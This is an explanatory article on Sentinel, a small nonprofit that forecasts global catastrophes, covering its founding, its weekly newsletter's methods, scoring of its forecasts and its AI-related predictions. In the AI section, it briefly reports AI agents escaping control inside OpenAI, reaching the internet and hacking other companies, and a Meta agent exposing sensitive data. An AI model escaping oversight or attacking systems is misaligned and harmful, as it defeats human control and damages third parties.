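# Sentinel: Nuño Sempere's team for forecasting and responding to global catastrophes

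## What is Sentinel, and why was it founded?

Sentinel is a small American nonprofit that looks for early signs of global catastrophe. Its software collects millions of news items a week, language models pick out the ones that seem important, and a handful of part-time forecasters read what remains and estimate how likely things are to get worse. Sentinel publishes the results in a free weekly newsletter, first called Sentinel Minutes and now called Sentinel Global Risks Watch. In one issue from late 2025, Sentinel's forecasters gave a 52% chance of a US airstrike on Venezuelan soil before December, down from 61% the week before, with individual estimates ranging from 36% to 65%. They also gave a 2.2% chance that the United States would carry out an explosive nuclear weapons test before 2027.

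A global catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a worldwide scale, such as nuclear war, a severe pandemic or an AI disaster. Writers set the threshold differently. When announcing a survey of such risks, the researcher Cremades (2026) set it at roughly anything that could kill a quarter of humanity or severely disrupt the systems everyone depends on, such as food and energy. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, so a pandemic that killed two billion people would be a global catastrophe but probably not an existential one. Most items in the brief are possible precursors, far smaller than either kind of catastrophe. The examples on Sentinel's 2024 homepage ranged from North Korean missile tests to a joke by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that the company already had "AGI" (roughly, human-level AI).

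Several of Sentinel's forecasters are superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. The word comes from the Good Judgment Project, in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock scored volunteers' predictions against real events. The forecasters' day-to-day work is open-source intelligence (OSINT), the analysis of publicly available information such as news, social media and satellite images.

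### From ALERT to Sentinel

The idea behind Sentinel predates the organisation. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Jan Kulveit helped launch Epidemic Forecasting, a research and policy effort that advised legislators and international bodies. Drawing on that experience, Leech and Kulveit (2022) argued in *Case for emergency response teams* that the best chance to influence a crisis may come while it is happening, when powerful people are making decisions. They proposed an Active Longtermist Emergency Response Team (ALERT), with 30 to 50 reservists, each at least 90% sure of being able to drop other work at two days' notice, and a dormant institution with money in reserve and someone monitoring world events. By October 2022 they had seed funding, a board and 50 candidate reservists, but the project then collapsed.

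Nuño Sempere had taken part in Epidemic Forecasting and read the ALERT proposal. According to his Manifund profile, he had also started Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong competitive record, and researched estimation at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute. In the history on Sentinel's website, he gives three reasons for taking up the idea. In early 2022, he and his colleague Misha Yagudin foresaw the Russian invasion of Ukraine about two weeks ahead. They made roughly $19,000 betting on prediction markets but were disappointed that they had not helped enough people get out of Ukraine or Russia. Sempere was also losing faith in long-range forecasts about AI. Finally, Samotsvety's estimates of nuclear risk had been well received, and readers reported using them to make decisions.

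So Sempere proposed a cheaper version of ALERT on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects in public. In *ALERT := Active Longtermist Emergency Response Team*, he asked a few people for $20,000 to $50,000 each and promised to add some of his own consulting income. Earlier attempts had sought a large budget first, which Sempere thought was a distraction because large funders are slow to trust anyone. Joel Becker offered $5,000, Isaak Freeman matched it, and Leech gave too. Becker also worried that an alarm might go off and nobody would respond, a concern that has remained ever since.

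The old project never passed on its list of reservists. It only pointed them to a new sign-up form, and most of them were lost in the transition. Nathaniel Cooke, an early collaborator, wanted to make decisions democratically, while Sempere preferred to delegate quickly, and Cooke left. Another supporter, Quinn Dougherty, objected to the word "longtermist", which describes the view that people should give the far future heavy weight when deciding what to do now, so the acronym became plain "Alert". Kulveit then insisted on a different name, and the project became Sentinel.

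Sentinel was probably founded in early 2024, though its history gives no founding date. The Manifund proposal cites a post of 7 November 2023, and Becker's comment refers to grants he wanted to make before 31 December, so the proposal dates from the last weeks of 2023. *Sentinel Funding Memo* (Munn, Sur and Sempere, 2024), which Sempere and Rai Sur wrote and Saul Munn reposted, dates the first $10,000 to March 2024.

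Sur had joined as cofounder by August of that year. He had previously been cofounder and chief technology officer of Alongside, a cryptocurrency startup that raised over $13 million. He had also worked at Microsoft on software for training AI models across many machines. At Sentinel he led emergency response, while Sempere ran the foresight team of forecasters. Sentinel spent part of its 2024 funding on incorporating in the United States, and by November 2025 it was a 501(c)(3), a tax-exempt charity under US law.

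### The argument for watching closely

Most work on catastrophic risk involves assuming how a catastrophe will happen and spending years preparing for it. In the funding memo, Sempere and Sur point out that such work gets very little feedback, so a wrong assumption can go unnoticed for a long time and the effort may be wasted. They add that the most damaging events are often "black swans", rare shocks that people find hard to imagine beforehand. But events become easier to foresee as they get close, and good forecasters can predict some of what will happen over the coming weeks and months. Governments tend to move slowly at that point, so a small team that notices early and acts fast could do good that long-range plans miss. In his first proposal, Sempere called this "a bet on variance", because the more surprising the future turns out to be, the better the project looks compared with its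 alternatives.

The claim about forecasting skill has the most evidence. Sempere and Yagudin correctly forecast the invasion of Ukraine, Samotsvety won a forecasting tournament by a wide margin, and Sentinel correctly expected the World Health Organization to declare mpox an international emergency in 2024. These results are evidence of skill at short range, but they don't show that the skill fades over decades, which is much harder to test because the answers take decades to arrive. The argument requires little more than that short-range skill is real and underused.

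Black swans are a bigger problem for Sentinel. Sempere says that forecasting suffers when you don't know the right question to ask, and a black swan is almost by definition an event nobody has asked about. Sentinel's approach therefore assumes that the question becomes visible some weeks before the disaster. Sometimes it does, as when Russia massed troops on Ukraine's border in plain view, or when an outbreak produces case reports. But a pandemic and a Russian attack on Ukraine were both easy to imagine years in advance, so Sentinel's best-known successes were not the black swans it was set up to catch. A disaster that developed inside a closed laboratory, or was over in an afternoon, would give a reader of public sources very little evidence. The founders assume that catastrophes come with several weeks of public warning often enough for the approach to work, but how often they do is an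 empirical question.

The founders' memo cites three cases as evidence that institutions are slow. VaccinateCA, a volunteer group drawn largely from the tech industry, phoned pharmacies during the COVID-19 vaccine rollout to find out who had doses, and built a better public list than the official one. World Central Kitchen served nearly four million meals in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria, according to its own marketing. Winfried Stöcker, a German doctor, made a COVID-19 vaccine in his private laboratory before the authorities stopped him, though the founders concede that the vaccine may have been inferior and the authorities may have been right. The first two cases show that small groups can sometimes beat governments, but the founders picked them because they went well, which leaves open how often such efforts fail. In all three cases the disaster was already widely reported, so none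 of them depended on early warning.

Early evidence that Sentinel could turn warnings into action was discouraging. It had warning of Iran's April 2024 attack on Israel a week before and again the day before, and it convened part of its reserve team, but no action followed. In a Manifund update that year, Sempere said he felt much better about detecting a Chinese invasion of Taiwan two weeks or a few days ahead than about doing anything about it. In the memo, the founders admit that the response arm is "unproven" and say they want to test it. JS Denain, a donor, commented on a later appeal, *fund sentinel for q4 2024*, that the brief had so far provided interesting facts but hadn't changed any decisions. Denain still expected to hear sooner than otherwise if bird flu became serious enough to act on.

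### Zhang's forecasting centre

Some of this reasoning predates Sempere's proposal. In *Early-warning Forecasting Center*, written at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Zhang (2022) observed that most forecasting work covers about a week to three years, while most arguments for its importance appeal to horizons of ten years or more. Zhang argued that short-range forecasts could reduce existential risk on their own, by giving a few weeks of lead time before a crisis. Zhang was unsure whether anyone can forecast well over the long range, and so made a case that did not depend on it.

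The imagined centre resembles a hedge fund, except that it turns data into probabilities instead of prices. Once mature, it employs 50 to 1,000 people, most of them not forecasters. "Cold teams" work through every question once every 3 to 12 months. "Signal teams" watch for news that should change a forecast, such as a cluster of unusual pneumonia cases, and "hot teams" then revise the estimates within a day. When the probability of, say, an existentially threatening pandemic crosses a preset threshold, the centre alerts a few trusted decision-makers. Forecasts stay private by default, partly because some could be dangerous to publish.

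Zhang also sketched variants, including one with an OSINT arm and one with a crisis response unit. Sentinel looks much like a combination of the two. It is hard to say how much it borrowed from Zhang, because the funding memo recommends Zhang's essay as further reading but Sempere names ALERT as the inspiration. Some of the same people were involved in both lines of thought, however. Zhang credits Yagudin with the complaint that effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources) had foreseen both COVID-19 and the Ukraine war but mostly squandered the advantage. Sempere has the same regret about Ukraine.

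The differences are large. In late 2025 Sentinel had five part-time forecasters. It publishes its estimates every week. Its forecasters raise the alarm when they judge a risk high enough, and the published plans give no fixed threshold. Zhang had also feared that the words "civilian intelligence" would draw unwelcome attention from governments, but Sentinel later publicly adopted the intelligence label.

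A commenter on the essay said that it mostly described how to improve short-range forecasting and gave little evidence that doing so would be useful. What would people do with the lead time that they couldn't have done otherwise, and how much would it be worth? Zhang agreed that the original title had oversold the piece and changed it. The objection applies almost entirely to Sentinel too.

### Sentinel and its neighbours

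In *Sentinel*, a fundraising post, Sur and Sempere (2025) contrast their organisation with four others, including Epoch AI and METR. Epoch AI collects data on trends in AI, and METR measures what AI models can do, including how long a task they can finish on their own. Sur and Sempere call this work "immensely valuable in some futures" but too brittle in many others, because a trend line helps only while the trend holds. Sentinel instead follows particular threats as they appear, for example through Reddit posts about people whose delusions grow in conversation with chatbots. Sur and Sempere overstate the contrast a little. METR also tests individual models for dangerous abilities, which is close to watching a specific threat, and measuring a trend carefully is one of the better ways to notice that something has changed.

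The Forecasting Research Institute studies forecasting methods and surveys experts and superforecasters. Sur and Sempere say that its academic papers take months or years, that Sentinel acts faster, and that Sentinel "may" choose its forecasters better. They offer no head-to-head scores to support the last claim. Sentinel's founding argument also depends on how forecasting skill changes with the time horizon, and evidence on that would come from research on forecasting methods.

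Sur and Sempere disagree most sharply with the AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios of how advanced AI might arrive. They think this kind of reasoning has a poor record when it combines many conditions. The arithmetic supports this, since if ten steps are each 80% likely given the ones before, the chance that all of them happen is only about 11%. They suggest that public anger over data centres' water use might slow AI down, or that autonomous drones might matter before chatbots do. But a scenario that is wrong in its details can still prepare people for something similar, and a team that works week by week will struggle to start anything that takes five years to build.

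### A changing description

Sentinel's 2024 appeal on Manifund described it as "a foresight and emergency response team". A year later Sur and Sempere called it "an open-source intelligence organization", and said they had given emergency response less weight that year because they lacked money. The 2024 memo already included the ambition of an "intelligence agency focused on existential risk", independent of any state. In March 2026 Sentinel's newsletter page still carried the 2024 wording. By July 2026 Sentinel's website described it as "a foresight team" and, further down the page, listed a "somewhat inactive" emergency response team.

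The weekly brief, by contrast, became more central to Sentinel's purpose. In the early history, Sempere calls it a by-product, provided as is, and says it was not the team's purpose. By November 2025, he and Sur were presenting it as how Sentinel builds the audience and reputation it would need in a crisis. Their list of inspirations also shifted toward warning. VaccinateCA and World Central Kitchen stayed on it, but the Famine Early Warning Systems Network replaced Stöcker's home-made vaccine.

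## How does Sentinel make its weekly forecasts, and how accurate are they?

Each weekly brief starts with Sempere's *Eye of Sauron*, a program that searches the internet for news of events that could kill more than a million people, or their precursors. It downloads articles from Google News, GDELT (a large public database of world news), a Chinese military news site, Wikipedia's current events page and several smaller feeds, including announcements of weapons sales. In 2024 it downloaded about two million items a week, according to the memo Munn and colleagues published. Language models filter out most of the articles, and the program groups the rest into clusters about the same event. A person then goes through the clusters in a text-only window, reading summaries, removing duplicates by keyword and saving whatever the forecasters should discuss.

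Sentinel has separate software for Twitter, and in 2025 it started on Reddit. Sur and Sempere wanted to follow about 100,000 Reddit forums, but even a shallow reading cost around 50 cents per forum, or $50,000 to read them all once. They found that a cheap model could read the posts first and pass only the promising ones to an expensive model. The risk is that a model might mistake an early sign of a new kind of disaster for noise, and forecasters can't discuss an item that has been filtered out.

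### From a news item to a probability

The issue of 20 April 2026 shows the next stage. The United States and Iran had been at war since late February and had reached a fragile ceasefire. That week the US seized an Iranian cargo ship, and hopes that Iran would reopen the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for much of the Gulf's oil, collapsed within days. In *Sentinel Global Risks Watch*, Sempere reports that some Iranian media had attacked their own foreign minister for suggesting that the strait would open. The forecasters took this as a sign of divisions inside Iran.

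To turn this into a probability, they needed a question with a clear answer, so they asked whether shipping would flow freely through the strait for more than a month by 3 November, the day of the US midterm elections. They decided not to count passage through an Iranian "toll booth". Iran would want money out of any peace deal, which made tolls likely, but it could also get the money through sanctions relief or the release of frozen assets. The aggregate forecast was 55%, with individual estimates from 45% to 64%. It would presumably have been higher if ships that paid the toll had counted.

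In March 2026 a reader asked what the printed figures were. Sentinel replied that the aggregate is the geometric mean of its own forecasters' estimates, and that the range runs from the lowest estimate to the highest. A geometric mean multiplies the n estimates together and takes the nth root:

aggregate = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

The combined forecast is closer to the low estimates than an ordinary average would be. On 19 January 2026, for instance, the forecasters gave an 8.6% chance that the Iranian regime would fall before March, with individual estimates from 2% to 49%. With five forecasters, an ordinary average would have been at least 11%, even if four of them had said 2%.

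Sentinel's reply doesn't specify whether the team averages probabilities or odds (the odds of a 20% event are 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4). Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 10% chance and another gives it 90%. The geometric mean of their probabilities is 30% for the event happening and also 30% for it not happening, which adds up to only 60%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 50% for each. Samotsvety (2024) labelled some of its estimates of long-range risk as geometric means of probabilities, and Sentinel may have inherited the practice. The choice can matter a lot when forecasters disagree widely about an event with a probability near 50%, but it hardly matters when the probabilities are small. For example, estimates of 10%, 2% and 0.8% pool to about 2.5% using probabilities and 2.6% using odds.

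The range can show disagreement that the aggregate hides. In the April issue, the forecasters put the chance of a US civil war by 2030 at 1.6%, or 2% if enough states join a compact to give the presidency to the winner of the national popular vote. That condition barely changed the aggregate, but it raised one forecaster's estimate from 2.5% to 7%. Sur sometimes has the forecasters debate such differences in public, as in an episode of *The Sentinel Podcast* about regime change in Iran.

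The team writes quickly, and mistakes get through. Sentinel's summary of the 16 February 2026 issue gives a 69% chance of a US strike on Iran before April and a 48% chance of one before July. These can't both be right, since any strike before April is also a strike before July.

Each title also carries a coloured marker. The early 2025 issues in MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast Sentinel Minutes* open with "Sentinel status: Greenish", and later ones have only a green or yellow symbol. When a reader asked for a legend, Sentinel answered that the codes were "a bit undefined". The marker gave no warning of the Iran war. It was green on 23 February 2026, when the forecasters thought a US strike on Iran by the end of March more likely than not, and yellow on 2 March, after the war had begun.

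### The forecasters

Sur and Sempere listed the team's members in November 2025. Lisa Murillo is a superforecaster who focuses on biological and geopolitical risks and also works for Samotsvety, the RAND Forecasting Initiative and the Swift Centre, another forecasting group. Vidur Kapur, who studied medicine and public health, forecasts for those three groups as well as for Good Judgment and a hedge fund. Tolga Bilge is a superforecaster and a policy researcher at ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to reduce risks from AI. Sempere also forecasts, as does a geopolitics specialist who remains anonymous. The founders say about half the team leans left and half leans right, and they think this mix makes warnings more credible to readers on the right.

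Bilge, who estimates AI risks for Sentinel, has also led a campaign for an international AI treaty. People who know the subject well commonly hold public positions on what to do about those risks. Pooling the forecasts limits how far any one forecaster can move the aggregate, but Sentinel doesn't say who made each estimate, so readers can't check for a pattern in one forecaster's estimates.

Sentinel's strongest credential is Samotsvety's result in CSET-Foretell, a forecasting competition run by a research centre at Georgetown University. The funding memo quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote that Samotsvety did about twice as well as the second-best team. The score compared forecasters with others who answered the same questions, so Samotsvety could not have won by picking easy ones.

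Samotsvety's result may not fully carry over to Sentinel. Sentinel's first four forecasters all came from Samotsvety, but a team's score doesn't show how much each member contributed. Sentinel's forecasters also write their own questions, rather than getting them from tournament organisers, and answer them to a weekly deadline. And winners tend to do a little worse afterwards. In the Good Judgment Project, about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. That rate is high enough to make the Samotsvety result worth something, but well short of a guarantee. When Munn called Samotsvety "far and away, the best forecasting team in the world", someone replying on the team's behalf said this was overstated. They named the Swift Centre, Good Judgment and the professional forecasters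 at Metaculus (a public forecasting site) as strong too, and claimed only an advantage in focus.

### Scoring individual forecasts

The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here n is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

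On 23 February 2026 Sentinel gave a 38% chance that the US would strike Iran by 8 March, 66% by the end of March and 79% by the end of June. The US and Israel attacked on 28 February, as Janes' *Iran conflict 2026* (2026) records, so all three answers were yes. The squared errors are (1 − 0.38)² = 0.384, (1 − 0.66)² = 0.116 and (1 − 0.79)² = 0.044, with an average of 0.181. One attack settled all three questions, so they are closer to one test of Sentinel's accuracy than three.

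Sentinel estimated the probability of a strike before April at 34% on 19 January, 66% on 26 January, 52% on 2 February, 69% on 16 February and 66% on 23 February. The average squared error over those five dates is 0.199, which is respectable but not exceptional. But these estimates were above 50% from late January onwards, a month before the strike, and that warning would have been very useful to someone with family or staff in the Gulf.

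The table lists other forecasts with known outcomes. Most come from the podcast summaries of the brief. The debt ceiling forecast is from an issue that Sempere reposted in full, and the one about Trump and Xi is from Sentinel's *CIA authorized to operate in Venezuela*.

| Date of forecast | Event | Forecast | Happened? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | US raises or abolishes its debt ceiling in 2025 | 98.5% | Yes | 0.000 |
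| March 2025 | Official finding of famine in any part of Gaza by the end of 2025 | 18% | Yes | 0.672 |
| March 2025 | US airstrikes on Iran's nuclear facilities by the end of April | 36% | No | 0.130 |
| March 2025 | Turkey's president Erdoğan out of power by the end of the year | 4% | No | 0.002 |
| April 2025 | Global recession in 2025 | 63% | No | 0.397 |
| April 2025 | Kilmar Abrego García, wrongly deported to El Salvador, back in the US by 17 June | 34% | Yes | 0.436 |
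| April 2025 | Trump invokes the Insurrection Act by July | 14% | No | 0.020 |
| October 2025 | Trump and Xi meet in person before 3 November | 89% | Yes | 0.012 |
| January 2026 | Iranian regime falls before March | 8.6% | No | 0.007 |
| February 2026 | Khamenei ceases to be Iran's Supreme Leader before April | 31% | Yes | 0.476 |
| March 2026 | Hormuz shipping back to 75% of its pre-war level before April | 39% | No | 0.152 |
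| March 2026 | The same, before May | 61% | No | 0.372 |

The average score in the table is 0.223, but the table is not a representative sample of Sentinel's work. It leans towards events that made headlines, partly because they were surprising. In five cases the forecasters were at least 86% sure of the answer, and they were right every time. The other seven average 0.376, considerably worse than a coin toss.

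Sentinel put the chance of a global recession at 63% five days after Trump announced tariffs larger than those of 1930. Within another week, he had cut most of them to 10%. The summary doesn't define a global recession, but no common definition fits 2025, when the world economy grew by about 3%. Haver Analytics' *Charts of the Week* (2025) noted that by December economists were raising their growth projections for 2026. Sentinel could fairly say that the facts changed, but its forecast needed to account for the chance that Trump would back down.

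The Gaza forecast is the worst in the table and also the most relevant to Sentinel's purpose. The official body that classifies hunger found famine in Gaza in August 2025. Three months before the forecast, Sempere had reported that an American early-warning network withdrew a famine warning for Gaza under political pressure, so the forecasters may have expected hunger without an official finding of famine. One forecaster said 50%, but another said 4%, and the geometric mean gives more weight to low estimates.

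In March 2025, six American stealth bombers moved to a base within range of Iran, and Sentinel published a special alert giving a 36% chance of a strike by the end of April. The forecasters had a concrete reason for that estimate, since these aircraft are among the few that can carry the largest bunker-busting bombs. No strike came by the end of April, but the US did bomb Iran's nuclear sites in June, so the danger was real even though the alert was wrong about the timing.

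Two forecasts about disease are harder to score. Sempere gives no probability for one of them, the mpox emergency of 2024. Forecasts of 55% and 95% would both count as anticipating it, but they would earn very different scores.

On 18 May 2026, Sentinel estimated that an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo would have caused 208 recorded deaths by 13 June, with individual estimates from 185 to 230. Suspected deaths had passed 200 a week later and were between 220 and 300 by 1 June, so the estimate was too low if suspected deaths count. The narrow range could also mislead readers, because it measured how closely the forecasters agreed with one another, not how sure they were. On 25 May, Sentinel published a 90% interval of 870 to 18,000 deaths by the end of June.

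### What the overall score means

In November 2025 Sur and Sempere gave Sentinel's overall Brier score as 0.1777 and included a calibration chart, which groups forecasts by their stated probability and plots how often the events happened. If the forecasts are well calibrated, events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. When readers asked for regular figures like these in March 2026, Sentinel pointed them to a separate note and said it could mention the note in the next newsletter.

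The founders say it is unclear what to compare 0.1777 with, because they don't select questions for difficulty. Two perfectly calibrated forecasters can expect very different scores solely because they answer different questions. If such a forecaster gives an event probability p, it happens with probability p, for a squared error of (1 − p)², and fails to happen with probability 1 − p, for a squared error of p². The expected score is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). A perfectly calibrated forecaster who only gave probabilities of 23% or 77% would therefore expect 0.177, almost exactly Sentinel's score. One who answered only questions like the one on the debt ceiling would expect about 0.015.

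Sentinel's scores are also hard to compare with those of outside forecasters, who answered different questions. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* reports a Brier score of 0.127 for the Metaculus community over all its questions. That looks much better than Sentinel's score, but it includes forecasts made late in a question's life, when the answer is often nearly known. AI Impacts calculates that a calibrated forecaster who was always 80% confident (a score of 0.16 on the scale used here) would have landed in the middle of the rankings in the Good Judgment tournament, and one who was always 93% confident (0.066) would have come close to the best superforecasters.

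A fair test would compare Sentinel's forecasts with someone else's on identical questions at the same time, as the CSET-Foretell score did for Samotsvety. Sentinel came close to this in a March 2025 brief, which gave a 48% chance of a 30-day ceasefire in Ukraine within six months and noted that the odds on Polymarket, a betting site, were 61% for a ceasefire of any length by July. Neither ceasefire happened, so Sentinel's forecast was closer, but the two questions had different terms. Readers would soon learn more from weekly comparisons on matching questions than from Sentinel's overall score.

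Some forecasts cannot be scored. In October 2025 Sentinel estimated that if Trump and Putin met in Budapest, there was a 14% chance that its own forecasters would "collectively judge" Russia and Ukraine to have agreed to substantive concessions. The forecasters would have decided the outcome themselves, and the meeting never took place. In April 2025 they rated the statement that the Trump administration had disobeyed the Supreme Court as "83% true". This is a reasonable way to express a judgment, but it will never resolve.

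### Rare disasters

Sentinel exists to catch catastrophes, and forecasts of such rare events are the hardest to check for accuracy. If 100 independent events each have a 1% chance of happening, the probability that none of them happens is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If each has a 2% chance, it is still 13%. So a forecaster who says 1% a hundred times and sees nothing happen has learned little about whether the true chance was 0.1%, 1% or 2%. The Brier score doesn't help much either, because when an event doesn't happen, a 1% forecast scores 0.0001 and a 2% forecast scores 0.0004.

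Sentinel's forecasts of rare events are even harder to check because the events aren't independent. A nuclear test, a civil war and the collapse of a treaty can all follow from the same political shock, so a hundred such forecasts provide much less evidence than a hundred forecasts of independent events would. The best available check is the forecasters' record on strikes, outbreaks and blockades, which happen often enough to score. Someone who forecasts those well is probably better than average at judging what might follow from them. But much more would have to happen for a strike on Iran to lead to nuclear war, and that record can't show whether the team's 1% estimate should have been 3%.

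### Who reads the brief

The newsletter grew from 552 subscribers in November 2024 to 3,936 a year later. By then Sentinel also had 21,900 followers on Twitter, where its posts drew between 1,000 and 30,000 views a week. The founders say it has readers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and in the US government. Sentinel's audience is small by newspaper standards, but it doesn't need a large one because it hopes to reach the right few hundred people in a crisis.

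Many of these readers seem to use the brief in place of the news. Munn called it almost his only news source, and Jaime Sevilla, another supporter, wrote that it had become his main source on topics outside AI. This fits JS Denain's remark that it hadn't changed his decisions. For such readers, the selection of stories may matter more than whether the forecast probability of a strike was 52% or 66%. The probabilities matter most to a reader who has decided in advance what to do if one gets high enough.

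## What has Sentinel forecast about AI?

The AI section of Sentinel's brief reads more like business and political news than the debate over whether AI will destroy humanity. In November and December 2025, Sentinel reported that Anthropic had disrupted a spying campaign run largely by AI, that Trump had signed an order to restrict state AI laws, and that METR had measured a record "time horizon" of about 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. This means the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long. In January 2026, Sentinel's forecasters gave a 31% chance that Elon Musk would win at least $40 billion in his lawsuit against OpenAI.

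In December, Sentinel's forecasters gave a 5.7% chance (3% to 15%) that US unemployment would rise above 10% at any point in 2026. The rate has passed 10% only twice since the Second World War, in the early 1980s and in 2020, so 5.7% is quite high for a single year that began with low unemployment.

The few people who forecast AI at Sentinel also follow wars and commodity markets, which helps them notice connections that an AI specialist might miss. In March 2026, Sempere reported that the closure of the Strait of Hormuz was about to cause a helium shortage, which would limit chip manufacturing and might slow AI development.

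Most of the AI questions close within about a year, often on 31 December, but a few run longer. In April 2026 the forecasters gave a 39% chance that at least two senators from each party would cosponsor an AI bill mentioning extinction or existential risk before 20 January 2029, and a 61% chance that they would do so for a bill mentioning widespread job losses.

### Superintelligence and loss of control

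Sentinel has published one forecast of when superintelligence will arrive, meaning an AI system much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Its forecasters made the estimate on 6 April 2026, after the researchers behind the AI Futures Project's best-known scenario had updated their own forecasts. They assumed that no government or company would slow AI down and that no catastrophe would intervene. Each forecaster gave the year by which they thought superintelligence was as likely as not to have arrived. In reply to a reader, Sentinel listed these medians as 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050.

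The middle of the forecasters' median dates for superintelligence is 2031. The brief first printed 2039, and Sentinel corrected it a week later. The corrected version still gave the range as 2028 to 2050, although none of the listed forecasters had a median of 2028. The forecasters disagreed widely. One saw a 10% chance of superintelligence by October 2027, while another thought there was at least a 10% chance that it would never arrive.

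A reader suggested a more precise definition of superintelligence. Sentinel answered that for a periodical it made little sense to "sweat the operationalization much". The reader replied that their own median date could be anywhere from a few years to a few centuries away, depending on the definition. The reader had the better argument, because a loose definition does little harm when a question closes in three weeks and everyone can see what happened, but it can matter more than anything else in a forecast of a date decades away.

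Sentinel doesn't appear to have published a date for human-level AI or an overall probability of AI catastrophe. The closest it has come to the latter was on 23 March 2026. After an AI agent at Meta reportedly exposed sensitive data to people who shouldn't have had access, Sentinel's forecasters gave a 5% chance (3% to 7%) that a loss-of-control incident would cause over $100 million in damages in 2026.

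Much more serious incidents followed within months. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May, reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July. Yudkowsky and So8res (Nate Soares) wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, so they have a reason to stress the alarming parts, but they link to accounts from OpenAI and one of the companies attacked. If the damage stayed under $100 million, Sentinel will score well on its forecast, but the question didn't cover the most important thing about the summer, that the agents got out at all.

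### The cyberattack forecasts of April 2026

In early April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of flaws in web browsers and operating systems, and gave access only to large technology and cybersecurity firms, for defensive work. The US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in bank chief executives to discuss the danger. On 20 April, Sempere published three estimates for the following year.

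The first was a 14% chance (5% to 25%) that a cyberattack or a campaign of attacks would cause over $15 billion in damage by 20 April 2027. The forecasters cited three email worms of the early 2000s, Mydoom, Klez and Sobig, as evidence that losses on this scale were possible, but the brief contains no calculation based on them. As a rough estimate, three attacks in about 25 years is 0.12 a year, which gives an 11% chance of at least one in a given year. By that estimate, the 14% forecast is only slightly above the historical rate, even though it was prompted by Mythos.

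But all three worms spread between 2001 and 2004. NotPetya, the most famous attack since then, is usually estimated to have caused about $10 billion in damage, which would fall short of the threshold. Someone who looked only at the past twenty years would start from a much lower probability and see 14% as a large increase. Which period is the better guide depends on whether AI in 2026 resembles email in 2001, a new technology that spread faster than people learned to defend it. The damage figures for the worms are also very rough, because they are estimates of the total cost of repairs and lost working time across huge numbers of computers.

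The second estimate was a 1.6% chance that an attack would cause the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, to close at least 27% below its previous level within ten trading days. That would be a steeper two-week fall than any in the 2008 financial crisis. If every attack that did this also caused over $15 billion in damage, the forecasters were expecting about one in nine attacks of that size to set off a historic crash. (The brief gives the top of the range as 3.5% in one place and 3% in another.)

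The third was a 95th percentile for damage, the amount that a forecaster thinks has only a 5% chance of being exceeded. The aggregate was $78 billion, and individual answers ranged from $10 billion to $300 billion. The brief also lists a "median" of $100 billion. This must be the middle forecaster's 95th percentile rather than a median estimate of damage, because damage can't have a 50% chance of exceeding $100 billion and only a 5% chance of exceeding $78 billion.

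The first and third estimates imply that an attack costing more than $15 billion would have about a one in three chance of costing more than $78 billion (5% divided by 14%). That matters to insurers and finance ministries, which can absorb a $15 billion loss more easily than a $78 billion one. All three forecasts remain open until 20 April 2027.

Anthropic's restrictions could only help for a while, because other developers would catch up. A week before the cyberattack estimates, the forecasters had predicted when an open-source model would match Mythos. Their average was 15 December 2026, with a 90% range from May 2026 to May 2028. This looks like a good forecast. In October, Epoch AI estimated that models anyone can download were six to seven months behind on cybersecurity. With that lag counted from early April, a downloadable model would match Mythos in October or November.

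### Other AI forecasts and their outcomes

The table shows where some of the other AI forecasts stood in early December 2026. They come from Sentinel's briefs and the summaries it publishes with its podcast.

| Date of forecast | Event | Forecast | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | A major AI lab holds a stock market listing in 2026 | 44% | Open for Anthropic and OpenAI |
| December 2025 | Anthropic tops Epoch AI's Capabilities Index on 31 December 2026 | 8% | Open |
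| March 2026 | AI solves a problem rated a "solid result" in Epoch AI's collection of open mathematical problems by the end of 2026 | 67% | Probably yes |
| April 2026 | Anthropic releases a public model that beats Mythos Preview on over half of the benchmarks labelled "agentic" and "coding" before 2027 | 73% | Almost certainly yes |
| May 2026 | OpenAI withdraws GPT-5.5 from the public before 2027 because of its use in cyberattacks | 7% | Open |
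| May 2026 | The US government regulates the release of all new frontier models by 3 November 2026 | 32% | Apparently no |

The 73% forecast came after unauthorised users had reportedly gained access to Mythos. Anthropic took less than two months to release Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards that blocked some requests, according to X-Risk Daily, a news digest. It has since released Fable 5.2. A public model from late 2026 is very unlikely to still trail an April preview on most coding tests, so the forecasters were right and could have been more confident.

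After reports that the White House might require a government review of every new model before its release, Sentinel's forecasters gave a 32% chance that an executive order or a law would "regulate the release of all new AI models from frontier laboratories". Two weeks later, Trump held back from signing a weaker order that only encouraged companies to submit their models. In the autumn, the government was still relying on voluntary commitments. The forecast's squared error was 0.10, which is fairly good, though the forecasters gave a lot of weight to a plan that faced industry objections and a six-month deadline.

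A stock market listing looked much more likely by the summer than it had in December. Anthropic filed confidentially in June, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion, and OpenAI announced a filing on 8 June, though companies that file don't always go on to list. The answer also depends on which developers count as "major", because two smaller Chinese ones, Zhipu and MiniMax, had listed in Hong Kong in January, and counting either would make the answer yes.

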